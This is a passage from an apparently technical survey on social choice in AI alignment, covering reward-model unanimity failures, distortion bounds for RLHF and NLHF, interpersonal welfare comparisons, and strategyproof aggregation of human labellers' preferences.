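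4. Move $c_0$ to $(\delta, \delta)$. Now all three principals prefer $c_0$ to $c_1$, but $-x-y$ gives $c_0$ a reward of $-2\delta$, which is below $c_1$'s reward of 0. By a standard continuity result, Berge's maximum theorem, the best polynomials for small $\delta$ stay close to $-x-y$. If $\delta$ is small enough, they all rank $c_0$ below $c_1$. ∎

Ge and colleagues' proof has the same structure. They first solve a case in which some answers coincide, then separate those answers slightly in a direction that all the principals prefer but that doesn't increase the fitted reward.

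Hollender and Kraiczy extend the unanimity result to small neural networks of the form

$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i \max\big(0,\; \langle a_i, x\rangle + \eta_i\big).$$

The reward model is a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of width $d$. Each term is constant on one side of a line and slopes on the other, so the network's graph is made of planar pieces joined at up to $d$ creases. For every width of two or more, unanimity can fail under some finite limit on the size of the parameters.

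The difficult step is to show that the network can't put a crease between the two answers that coincide at the start. The creases divide the plane into at most $1 + d + d(d-1)/2$ regions. Hollender and Kraiczy arrange the other answers in $d$ strips, each needing a different slope, and put three times as many answers in each strip as this maximum number of regions. At least three answers in each strip must then share a region, which fixes the slope there. Producing all these slopes takes every crease, so none is left to separate the coinciding pair.

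These theorems are limited because they fix the model's complexity before constructing a set of answers on which unanimity fails. The construction uses 14 answers for a cubic polynomial and 27 for a network of width two. If we fix the answers first, a polynomial of high enough degree can match any scores we like, and unanimity returns for those answers. Greater flexibility therefore helps with the answers in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee unanimity on new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the impossibility extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

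### Changing the rule

Ge and colleagues first try a loss that penalises the reward model only for contradicting a majority, regardless of the majority's size. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule based only on which answer each majority prefers can guarantee unanimity.

Their proof uses four features, five principals and nine answers, again with a central answer that beats all the others but that no direction can rank first. Any rule must therefore rank some other answer above it. Whichever answer that is, there is a preference profile with exactly the same majorities in which all five principals prefer the central answer to it. Because the rule depends only on the majorities, it gives the same ranking for that profile and so violates unanimity.

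Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule that also uses unanimous preferences, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that wins the most majority contests, among those that some direction could put there without changing the places already filled or reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, ranks first any answer that a majority ranks first, and never demotes the winner because a principal ranked it higher.

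The rule has several costs:

- It needs to know the majority's preference on every pair, and which preferences are unanimous. Developers would have to estimate both, because annotators judge only a few pairs each.
- It can require solving a number of optimisation problems proportional to the square of the number of answers.
- It assumes that every principal's ranking comes from a direction in the embedding. Otherwise, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, there may be no direction that respects all the unanimous preferences, and the rule returns nothing.
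- It can give two groups the same ranking when each is considered alone, and a different ranking when they are pooled.

It also settles only the order of the answers. The policy step depends on the sizes of the reward differences, so developers would still need another way to choose those sizes.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about principals' rankings by adding a separate correction to each answer's linear reward. They compute the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and every majority preference, except for some majority preferences they set aside to break any Condorcet cycles. A solution always exists, but the corrections apply only to answers in the training data. For new answers, developers can use only the linear part, which may still violate unanimity and majority preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also propose a version that penalises the linear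 part for its own mistakes.

### Changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change which answers the annotators compare. In the linear model, a comparison affects the fit only through the difference between the two answers' positions. The direction of that difference determines who prefers which answer, and its length affects how much the comparison influences the fit. They prove that the fit respects unanimity, even for answers outside the training data, if the differences all have the same length and cover all directions uniformly, and if at least two principals have different directions. The loss must also be convex, never decreasing, bounded below and rising at zero.

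A short argument shows why. Uniform data look the same from every angle, so among reward directions of a given length, each principal's part of the loss depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and that principal's direction $v_i$, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose the fit reversed a unanimous preference. Then some direction $x$ of length one would have $\langle v_i, x \rangle > 0$ for every principal but $\langle \theta, x \rangle < 0$. The mirror image $\theta' = \theta - 2\langle \theta, x\rangle x$ has the same length as $\theta$, and

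$$\langle \theta', v_i \rangle = \langle \theta, v_i \rangle - 2\langle \theta, x\rangle \langle x, v_i\rangle > \langle \theta, v_i \rangle$$

for every principal. So $\theta'$ is closer to all the principals and has a lower loss, which means that $\theta$ wasn't the best fit. ∎

Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. In the example with one principal, this turns the fitted direction to about 47 degrees from the horizontal axis, just past the 45 degrees needed to rank C above B. But if we add a fourth answer at (2, 0), five of the six comparisons point almost along the horizontal axis, so the fitted direction turns back to about 23 degrees and the model again ranks B above C. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample showing that uniform directions without equal lengths aren't enough either.

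Covering all directions is much harder in an embedding with hundreds or thousands of features. Developers can compare only answers that a person or model has written, and these may hardly differ in some directions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions and collecting more where necessary. They leave open how many comparisons an approximate guarantee would require.

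Even perfectly uniform data don't restore majority consistency. If 51% of principals have the direction (1, 0) and 49% have (0, 1), majority consistency requires the reward to follow (1, 0) exactly, but the fitted direction is close to halfway between them. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the property is desirable here, since a swing of two percentage points would turn the required direction by 90 degrees. The compromise seems better in this case, and losing unanimity is more serious than losing majority consistency.

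### How often does this happen?

Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on using AI to help groups find common ground. In these data, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. The researchers sampled 500 questions, turned the 2,000 statements into lists of 768 numbers with a standard embedding model, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. They repeated this with fewer features, and counted how many of the groups' preferences each fitted reward reversed:

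| Features | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 31.4% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 26.4% |
| 768 | 2.2% | 22.7% |

Violations become rarer as the number of features grows, as we'd expect if shared parameters cause them. But the number of features doesn't explain all of them. With all 768, Nasipuri and colleagues' method found a linear reward that reversed only 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the other majority preferences. With 500 features, however, their method reversed more unanimous preferences than the Bradley–Terry fit did (5.1% compared with 3.3%).

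The theorem may not account for all the remaining violations. The researchers capped every weight at 1 in absolute value and stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps, and either limit could have added errors. Some of the reversed majorities would probably remain even with free scores. Unanimity among five people also doesn't imply unanimity in the population. If 80% of a population prefers one statement to another, the members of a random group of five will all prefer it about a third of the time.

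These rates also describe a linear layer on a frozen embedding, tested on the same statements used to fit it. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the embedding along with the last layer. This gives the reward model more freedom to separate answers that people see as different, so it may violate unanimity less often on its training data. The experiment doesn't test this, or measure how often a reward model reverses unanimous preferences between new answers.

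## How much is lost when principals only say which of two answers they prefer?

A comparison records which answer a principal prefers, but not how strongly. The strength of the preference doesn't matter when all the principals prefer the same answer, but it can matter a great deal when they disagree, because an answer that slightly benefits many people may seriously harm a few.

### Two populations that make the same choices

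Suppose developers compare answers Y and Z in two populations. In the first, 70% of people gain 1 from getting Y instead of Z, and the other 30% lose 3. In the second, everyone gains 0.104. If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own rewards, the share of choices that go to Y is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) \approx 52.6\%, \qquad \sigma(0.104) \approx 52.6\%.$$

Collecting more comparisons would not help the developers tell the two populations apart. Switching from Z to Y lowers average welfare by 0.2 in the first population and raises it by 0.104 in the second, so no rule that uses only the comparison shares can choose correctly in both.

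The shape of the logistic curve causes this. Someone who gains 1 chooses Y 73% of the time, 23 points above an even split, while someone who loses 3 chooses it 5% of the time, 45 points below. The loss is three times as large as the gain but moves the choice only about twice as far. Halpern and colleagues note that average welfare can be determined from the shares only if the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in reward.

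We would learn even less from people who never made mistakes. The first population would then split 70 to 30 whether the minority lost 3 or 300. Some randomness in people's choices is useful because it carries a little information about how much they care.

### Distortion

We can still ask how bad the damage can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it with a concept from voting theory. Each person $i$ gets a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 from answer $y$, and $W$ is the average utility over the population. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio

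$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{W(\text{best available policy})}{W(\text{policy the rule returns})},$$

given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half of what it could have had.

Earlier work assumed that voters always report their true order, and its results were bleak. With $m$ options, even rules that use chance have a distortion that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, and the Borda count's is infinite. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people choose with some randomness:

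$$P(i \text{ chooses } y \text{ over } z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big).$$

The parameter $\eta$ measures how sharply people choose. At $\eta = 0$ everyone tosses a coin. At $\eta = 4.6$, somebody comparing an answer worth 1 to them with an answer worth nothing picks the worthless one 1% of the time. (The two populations above fit this model if we divide all their gains and losses by 3 and set $\eta = 3$.)

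Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is close to 1 when $\eta$ is small and close to $\eta/2$ when it is large. NLHF, which trains a policy to hold its own against every other policy, achieves exactly this bound. RLHF without a penalty for straying from the base model always gives the Borda winner, and its distortion is strictly worse than $D(\eta)$ but at most $D(\eta)^2$. For large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, twice that of NLHF. Their formulas give these values:

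| Chance of picking a worthless answer over a perfect one | $\eta$ | Distortion of NLHF, the best possible | Distortion of RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.14 to 1.21 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 to 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 to 11.97 |

The guarantees get worse as people more reliably choose the answer they prefer because, as before, more reliable choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

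### Why no rule can do better

The proof hides one good answer among many mediocre ones. A small share $p$ of people get 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from A and a small amount $\varepsilon$ from each of the others. Choose $p$ so that

$$p\,\big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big) = (1-p)\,\big(\sigma(\eta\varepsilon) - \tfrac12\big).$$

A then wins exactly half of its comparisons with each other answer. The other answers also tie with one another, because each person values them all equally. With one comparison per person, the data are a series of fair coin tosses and contain no clue about which answer is A. Whatever the rule does, there is some way of assigning the labels so that it gives A with probability at most $1/m$. With many answers, it therefore achieves little more than $(1-p)\varepsilon$, while always giving A would achieve $p$. The ratio is

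$$\frac{p}{(1-p)\,\varepsilon} = \frac{\sigma(\eta\varepsilon) - \frac12}{\varepsilon\,\big(\sigma(\eta) - \frac12\big)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - \frac12} = D(\eta) \quad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0. \;∎$$

With $\eta = 4.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the share $p$ is 2.3%. A is worth 0.023 on average and every other answer about 0.010, so the ratio is close to its maximum even though no answer could have given this population much. The bound therefore sounds worse than it is, but the same construction can also cause a large loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, A is worth 0.43 and the others 0.23. The ratio is only 1.85, but the population loses a fifth of the whole scale.

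NLHF's matching guarantee has an even shorter proof. Let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \frac12)/\eta$, which is never more than $1/4$. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u - v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\big).$$

If $u \ge v$, this holds because the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $1/4$. If $u < v$, it holds because the curve lies below the straight line joining its values at $-\eta$ and 0, which has slope $\ell$. Now let $u$ be a person's utility from an answer drawn from the NLHF policy, and $v$ their utility from an answer drawn from the best policy. NLHF at least ties with every rival on average, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average of the right-hand side must be too, which gives $\frac14 W_{\text{NLHF}} \ge \ell\, W_{\text{best}}$, and so the ratio is at most $1/(4\ell) =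 D(\eta)$. ∎

### Staying close to the base model

Gölz and colleagues treat the usual penalty for deviating from the base model as a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. The proof for NLHF still holds, because this best policy is one of those that NLHF has to tie with. But the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

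An example with three answers and $\eta = 4.6$ shows how. For 96% of people, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.22 and B is worth 0. For the other 4%, B is worth 1 and both A and C are worth 0. Suppose C makes up 99% of the answers that developers sample for comparison, with A and B splitting the rest. Almost every comparison of A or B is then against C, and B wins slightly more of these (4.9%) than A does (4.6%) because the 4% strongly prefer B to C. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, although 70% of people would choose A over B.

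This does no harm if the model can answer C. But suppose the base model gives A and B half the time each, and C so rarely that the penalty keeps training from raising it noticeably. Strong optimisation then moves almost all the probability to B. Average welfare falls from 0.13 before training to 0.04, while always answering A would have achieved 0.21, about 5 times as much. At $\eta = 6.9$, a similar population can raise that ratio to about 36. Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if developers don't draw the two answers in each comparison independently.

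The example depends on annotators judging answers that the model hardly ever gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, proves that this mismatch causes the exponential loss in a version of RLHF that caps the fitted rewards. In a typical case, the distortion grows roughly as $\eta B$, where $B$ is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the base model. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order $\eta$, the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers who collect comparisons of the base model's own answers are therefore fairly safe from this failure, but those who reuse comparisons of another model's answers may not be.

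### Averages can hide a group that loses

A policy that does well on average may still serve some groups badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to groups that the developers name in advance and can recognise when a user logs in. Their method learns one policy that responds to a user's group memberships. With enough data, it achieves a distortion of at most $D(\eta)$ in every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group, even if the groups overlap.

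The guarantee improves when a group's members like the same things. Suppose a group's best single policy gives its members, on average, 0.05 less than their personal favourites would. At $\eta = 4.6$, the method then loses at most $(D(\eta) - 1) \times 0.05$, or about 0.07, compared with that best policy.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with NLHF. These losses are small, but choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than choosing among open-ended text responses.

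### One question per person can't reveal inequality

Developers may also care about inequality between people who belong to no known group. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers have an average utility of 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, favours the first answer, since $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$. Subtracting some multiple of the standard deviation from the average also favours the first answer.

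*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person isn't enough for such goals. For example, one population might be split evenly between people who want longer answers and people who want shorter ones, with nobody caring about tone. A second might be split evenly over how formal the tone should be, with nobody caring about length. Any comparison would split either population 50 to 50. An egalitarian developer should leave length unchanged for the first population and tone unchanged for the second, but the data don't show which population they came from.

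Two questions per person are enough to tell the two populations apart. Each person compares the current answer with one that is much longer and slightly more formal, then with one that is much longer and slightly less formal. In the first population, anyone who prefers one of these alternatives to the current answer also prefers the other, whereas in the second nobody prefers both.

The general result rests on a symmetry. If we reversed all of somebody's preferences, each of their choices would flip. Single choices therefore reveal only averages of quantities that change sign under this reversal, such as utility itself. The spread of utilities depends on their squares, which don't change sign. Neither does the product of two choices by the same person, if we score them as $+1$ and $-1$, so pairs of choices supply the missing half of the information. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons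 per person determine the entire distribution of preferences in the population, under these conditions:

- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features in a known embedding.
- Everyone's list of weights has the same length, so nobody has stronger preferences overall than anyone else.
- For every direction in the embedding, developers can find two answers that differ in that direction.

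A single graded question, such as "do you strongly prefer this answer?", also suffices for almost any threshold of "strongly". It breaks the symmetry because an indifferent person says no even if the answers are swapped. Developers must then control both the direction in which the two answers differ and how far apart they are.

Under the same conditions, one ordinary comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average welfare. This seems to contradict the example of Y and Z, but the second condition assumes the information that the comparisons lack. If people cared only about the choice between Y and Z, equal lengths would mean that each person in the minority lost as much as each person in the majority gained, and the method would wrongly favour Y in the first population.

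The third condition is demanding because, as with unanimity, real answers may hardly differ in some directions. A more immediate obstacle is that developers usually don't record which annotator made which comparison, so they can't link two choices by the same person even when they have both. Keeping anonymous identifiers would easily fix this, but the training method would also have to use them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and NLHF when people answer several questions, and both methods use only the totals for each pair.

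### Best-of-three questions and response times

When someone picks the best of three answers, a single reply shows that they prefer it to both of the others. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C, and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would in a second population split between B over A over C and C over A over B. But if asked for the best of three, nobody in the first population picks B, and nobody in the second picks A. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a model with hidden utilities and under suitable structural conditions, answers to best-of-three questions identify essentially everything about the population's preferences.

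Some work also uses the time people take to choose. A quick choice suggests a large difference in value, so response times might show that the minority in the first example has more at stake than the majority. But people also slow down when a text is long or something distracts them, and some read faster than others. To infer strength of preference from response times, developers would have to assume that the same delay indicates the same strength of preference in different people.

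### Can one person's gain be compared with another's loss?

Every result about average welfare relies on an assumption of this kind. If person $i$ has their own sharpness $\eta_i$, their choices depend only on the product $\eta_i\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))$, so no number of comparisons from that person can separate the two factors. Someone who chooses consistently may care a lot, or may just be careful. By giving everybody the same $\eta$, Gölz and colleagues treat consistency as a measure of how much people care.

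Adding up utilities therefore requires a common unit. Distortion also requires a common zero point, because it is a ratio. In the example where A is worth 0.023 and the rest 0.010, moving the zero point down by 0.1 would not change anyone's choices or the size of the loss, but the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. Nash welfare does not require a common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and does not change the order of the answers. It still requires a zero point for each person.

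The classic objection is that comparisons of welfare between people have no factual content. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. If that's right, a statement like "average welfare fell by 0.2" only reports a choice of units. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarises John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem: if a social preference obeys the axioms of expected utility and is indifferent whenever every individual is, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves the weights open, and choosing them amounts to deciding how one person's gain compares with another's.

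One reply is that people make these comparisons all the time, as when they judge that a patient in agony needs a doctor more than one with a cold, and that rough comparisons are often enough. Amartya Sen formalized this idea. Suppose one unit of loss to the minority who dislike Y counts as much as $k$ units of loss to the majority. Switching from Z to Y then changes average welfare by $0.7 - 0.9k$, which is negative only if $k$ is above 0.78. Anyone unsure of the units by a factor of two can't tell whether Y is better. But if the minority lost 10 instead of 3, Y would be worse even at $k = 0.25$.

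Another reply is to treat equal scales as a rule of fairness, like one person one vote, without claiming that people's feelings are equally strong. This is coherent, but it gives someone with a mild preference about prose style the same weight as someone whose health depends on the answer. Yet if we refuse to compare the strength of people's preferences at all, Arrow's impossibility returns. For a chatbot, rough comparisons seem defensible when one side risks serious harm and the other a minor inconvenience, but they are a poor basis for deciding a close dispute over tone.

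## Can a rule stop principals from gaining by misreporting their preferences?

The results so far assume that principals report their preferences truthfully. But a principal who knows how a rule works may get a better outcome by lying. A rule is strategyproof if no principal can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report.

### Manipulating a Borda vote

Suppose nine principals rank three answers as follows, and ties go to A:

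| Principals | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | A | B | C |
| Three | B | A | C |
| One | B | C | A |

A and B tie at 13 Borda points, and A wins the tie. If one of the three principals in the middle row falsely ranks A last, below C, then A drops to 12 points and B, that principal's favourite, wins.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences to a reward model, because an ideally fitted model ranks answers by Borda score, which is open to this kind of manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that collecting feedback is partly a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when participants pursue their own interests.

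If enough principals misreport their preferences, they can all end up worse off. Suppose five principals rank answer A over B over C and four rank B over A over C, so all nine put C last. With honest comparisons, C loses every comparison and the trained policy practically never gives it. Now suppose each group claims to rank the other's favourite last. C then wins four ninths of its comparisons with A and five ninths of those with B. If the base model gives all three answers equally often, the policy trained at optimisation strength $\beta = 1$ gives C 33% of the time.

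### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that many other rules share this weakness with the Borda count. If a rule accepts every possible ranking, always returns one answer, and can return at least three different answers, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one principal always gets its favourite among the answers the rule can return. With only two possible answers, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the answer you like less can only help that answer.

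The proof turns a strategyproof rule into a ranking that meets Arrow's conditions. For brevity, we assume that no principal ranks two answers equally, and we leave out any answers the rule never returns. The proof depends on the fact that if the rule returns X, and a principal changes its ranking without moving any answer from below X to above X, the rule still returns X.

To see why, suppose the rule returned Y after the change. If the principal preferred Y to X in the old ranking, it could have gained by reporting the new one. If it preferred X to Y, it still does in the new ranking, so a principal whose true ranking was the new one could gain by reporting the old one. In either case, the rule would not be strategyproof.

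So the rule returns X whenever everyone ranks X first. We can reach any such profile by starting from one where the rule returns X, lifting X to the top of every ranking, and rearranging the rest.

To compare any two answers X and Y, we move both to the top of every principal's ranking, keep each principal's order between them, and see which one the rule returns.

- The rule must return X or Y. If it returned Z, it would still do so after we put X above Y for everyone, although everyone would then rank X first.
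- The comparison respects unanimity, because if everyone prefers X to Y, then X is at the top of every ranking.
- It satisfies IIA, because rearranging the answers below X and Y doesn't change the result.
- It has no cycles. If we move three answers to the top, the rule returns one of them, say X. It still returns X if we then lower either of the other two, so X ranks above both.

By Arrow's theorem, this ranking has a dictator. Suppose the dictator's favourite is D but the rule returns W. Moving D and W to the top lifts nothing from below W to above it, so the rule still returns W. The ranking then puts W above D against the dictator's wishes, which is impossible. ∎

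The theorem guarantees only that some principal could gain by misreporting in at least one profile. It doesn't show how often that happens, and a principal usually needs to know something about the other reports to gain by lying. In the nine-principal vote, the lie worked because A and B were tied.

### Serial dictatorship

In a serial dictatorship, the first principal narrows the options to its favourites, and the next chooses among those. Suppose an assistant could give four answers, two of which include a safety warning. If the first principal cares only that the answer includes a warning, the second principal picks between those two.

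No principal can gain by lying in a serial dictatorship. A principal has no influence over which options are left when its turn comes, and later principals can only choose among options that it likes equally well. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that every strategyproof rule similarly gives each principal its favourite item from a menu determined by the other principals' reports. In a serial dictatorship, however, the menu can shrink quickly, and if the first principal ranks no options as tied, nobody else has any influence.

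### Rules that use chance

A rule that returns a probability distribution over answers is strategyproof if no principal can raise its expected utility by misreporting its ranking, whatever utilities underlie that ranking. In 1977, Gibbard described all such rules for principals whose rankings have no ties. As *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) summarises the result, each is a lottery over unilateral rules, which depend on only one principal's report, and duple rules, which can return only one of two fixed answers.

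One such lottery resembles the Borda count. It draws two answers and one principal at random and returns whichever answer that principal prefers, so each answer's probability is proportional to its Borda score. For the nine principals from the earlier sections, five ranking A over B over C and four ranking B over C over A, the lottery returns A 37% of the time, B 48% and C 15%. No principal can gain by lying, but the lottery sometimes returns C even though all nine prefer B.

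If there are three or more answers and we require unanimity, only random dictatorships remain. Unanimity means that the rule never returns an answer when everyone prefers the same other one. A random dictatorship draws one principal, with probabilities fixed in advance, and returns that principal's favourite answer. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, note that only one random dictatorship treats all principals alike, the one that gives each the same chance. For the nine principals, it returns A 56% of the time and B 44%.

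This rule preserves diversity, since an answer that 5% of principals rank first appears 5% of the time. It also doesn't require a separate model for each principal. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if utilities are linear in known features, a single model can give every principal the same expected welfare as the random draw, or come arbitrarily close.

However, random dictatorship can miss a good compromise. Suppose each of ten principals has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that principal and 0 to the others. An eleventh answer is everyone's second choice, worth 0.8 to each. Random dictatorship gives each principal its favourite a tenth of the time, for an expected value of 0.1. All ten would be better off with the eleventh answer, but the rule never returns it because nobody ranks it first. This doesn't violate unanimity, because every answer the rule returns is somebody's favourite.

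Ties cause another problem, and they are common when some answers are rewordings of others. The natural way to extend random dictatorship to ties is to draw a random order of principals and run a serial dictatorship. In an example by Brandl and colleagues with four principals, this gives two answers a probability of 5/12 each and two others 1/12 each, although all four principals would prefer an equal chance of each of the first two. They prove that with at least four principals and four answers, no extension of random dictatorship can prevent both this inefficiency and manipulation while treating all principals alike and all answers alike.

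Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if annotators make no errors. This holds for a model that chooses between two given answers with the probabilities that the fitted reward predicts, on the same mix of comparisons as in training. Such a model works much like the Borda lottery above. The usual policy step instead concentrates probability on the answers with the highest rewards, which brings back the incentive to lie.

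### What strategyproofness costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who lie to influence the final policy. One method they examine fits a separate linear reward for each labeller and chooses the policy with the highest total. In their simplest example, two labellers judge answer $a$, with features (0.5, 0.5), and answer $b$, with features (0.75, 0):

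| | Answer $a$ | Answer $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value to labeller 1, with weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to labeller 2, with weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1's claimed value, with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Labeller 1 switches the policy from $a$ to $b$ by labelling comparisons as if it disliked the second feature, and this leaves labeller 2 with nothing.

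A single labeller's misreport can eliminate almost all of the total welfare. Suppose ten labellers each value $a$ at about 0.1 and $b$ at 0, while an eleventh values $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 0.01. Answer $b$ also scores high on a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows, $b$ narrowly wins, and total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01. This attack relies on the ten having weak preferences. If the method rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, one labeller could no longer outweigh the other ten.

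Kleine Buening and colleagues' main negative result is that, with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. For methods that return one answer, the proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must be either a dictatorship or limited to two possible answers. A dictatorship may return an answer that only the dictator values, even when another answer is worth almost as much to the dictator and a lot to everyone else. A method limited to two answers does even worse when everyone wants a third.

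The proof for methods that use chance has a gap, because it assumes that every unilateral rule (one that depends on a single labeller's ranking) is a dictatorship. Picking a labeller at random and tossing a coin between their first and second choices is also strategyproof. In the proof's example, where everyone has the same second choice, this achieves more than half of the best welfare. For methods that use only rankings, a harder example restores the bound. Each labeller has a hundred near-favourites of its own, with the shared answer ranked at a random place among them, so a lottery that depends on one labeller's ranking will rarely pick the shared answer.

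If utilities are never negative, the bound can't be lower, because random dictatorship always achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare. Each labeller has a $1/k$ chance of getting its favourite policy, which it values at least as much as the policy that is best on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure welfare relative to choosing at random, so a policy can do net harm. They prove that random dictatorship then guarantees no fixed fraction of the best welfare. The worst cases involve a small group that strongly opposes something most people mildly prefer. Their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers contained no such extreme conflict, and random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best welfare.

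### Single-peaked preferences and the median

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that principals may rank the options in any order. The classical way to avoid its conclusion is to consider only single-peaked preferences, where each principal has a favourite point, or peak, on a single scale, such as an answer's length.

Suppose five principals must decide how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels, or peaks, are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, as in an exercise from the Stanford chapter. If the developers use the average, 5.4, the principal at 7 can raise it to 6 by reporting 10. If they use the median, 5, reporting 10 changes nothing, and reporting less than 5 moves the result further from 7. For the other principals too, a lie either leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from the liar's peak.

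Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median rule stays strategyproof when developers add fixed, made-up peaks. With four extra peaks at 10, the median of all nine peaks is 9, so the chatbot follows the most cautious of the five principals. Developers therefore have many strategyproof rules to choose from.

Preferences about length, formality or caution may often be single-peaked, at least for one type of prompt. But even on a single scale, some people might want a medical question either answered in full or refused, and dislike a vague answer in between. With several scales, developers can take the median on each only if people's preferences on one don't depend on the others. According to the Stanford chapter, this is doubtful for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm. Border and Jordan proved that for one standard class of preferences, allowing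 even slight interactions between scales brings back the dictatorship result.

Strategyproofness is also easier to achieve when every profile has a Condorcet winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) studies the set of all such profiles. With an odd number of voters, always choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof on this set. But if the rule must work on a larger, sufficiently connected set, and must choose each answer with certainty for some profile, only random dictatorships are strategyproof.

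This escape assumes that no lie creates a cycle. Suppose three principals have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-B-A. B is the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery always returns B. If the third principal reports C-A-B instead, the majorities form a cycle and the lottery returns each answer with probability 1/3. If that principal values C at 1, B at 0.2 and A at 0, the lie doubles its expected utility from 0.2 to 0.4. Nash learning from human feedback aims for the maximal lottery, so it can be manipulated too.

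### A median of reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to RLHF in an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit a linear reward to each labeller's own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each labeller's weights.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins.
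4. Choose the policy whose worst score across all these medians is highest.

Under the paper's assumptions, rewards are linear in known features, and a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently to any value in a fixed range. If the fitted weights were exact, the best policy would depend only on the sign of each feature's median weight across labellers. A labeller who wants more of a feature can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, because their own weight is already positive.

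With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, estimation errors leave labeller $i$ a possible gain from lying of at most

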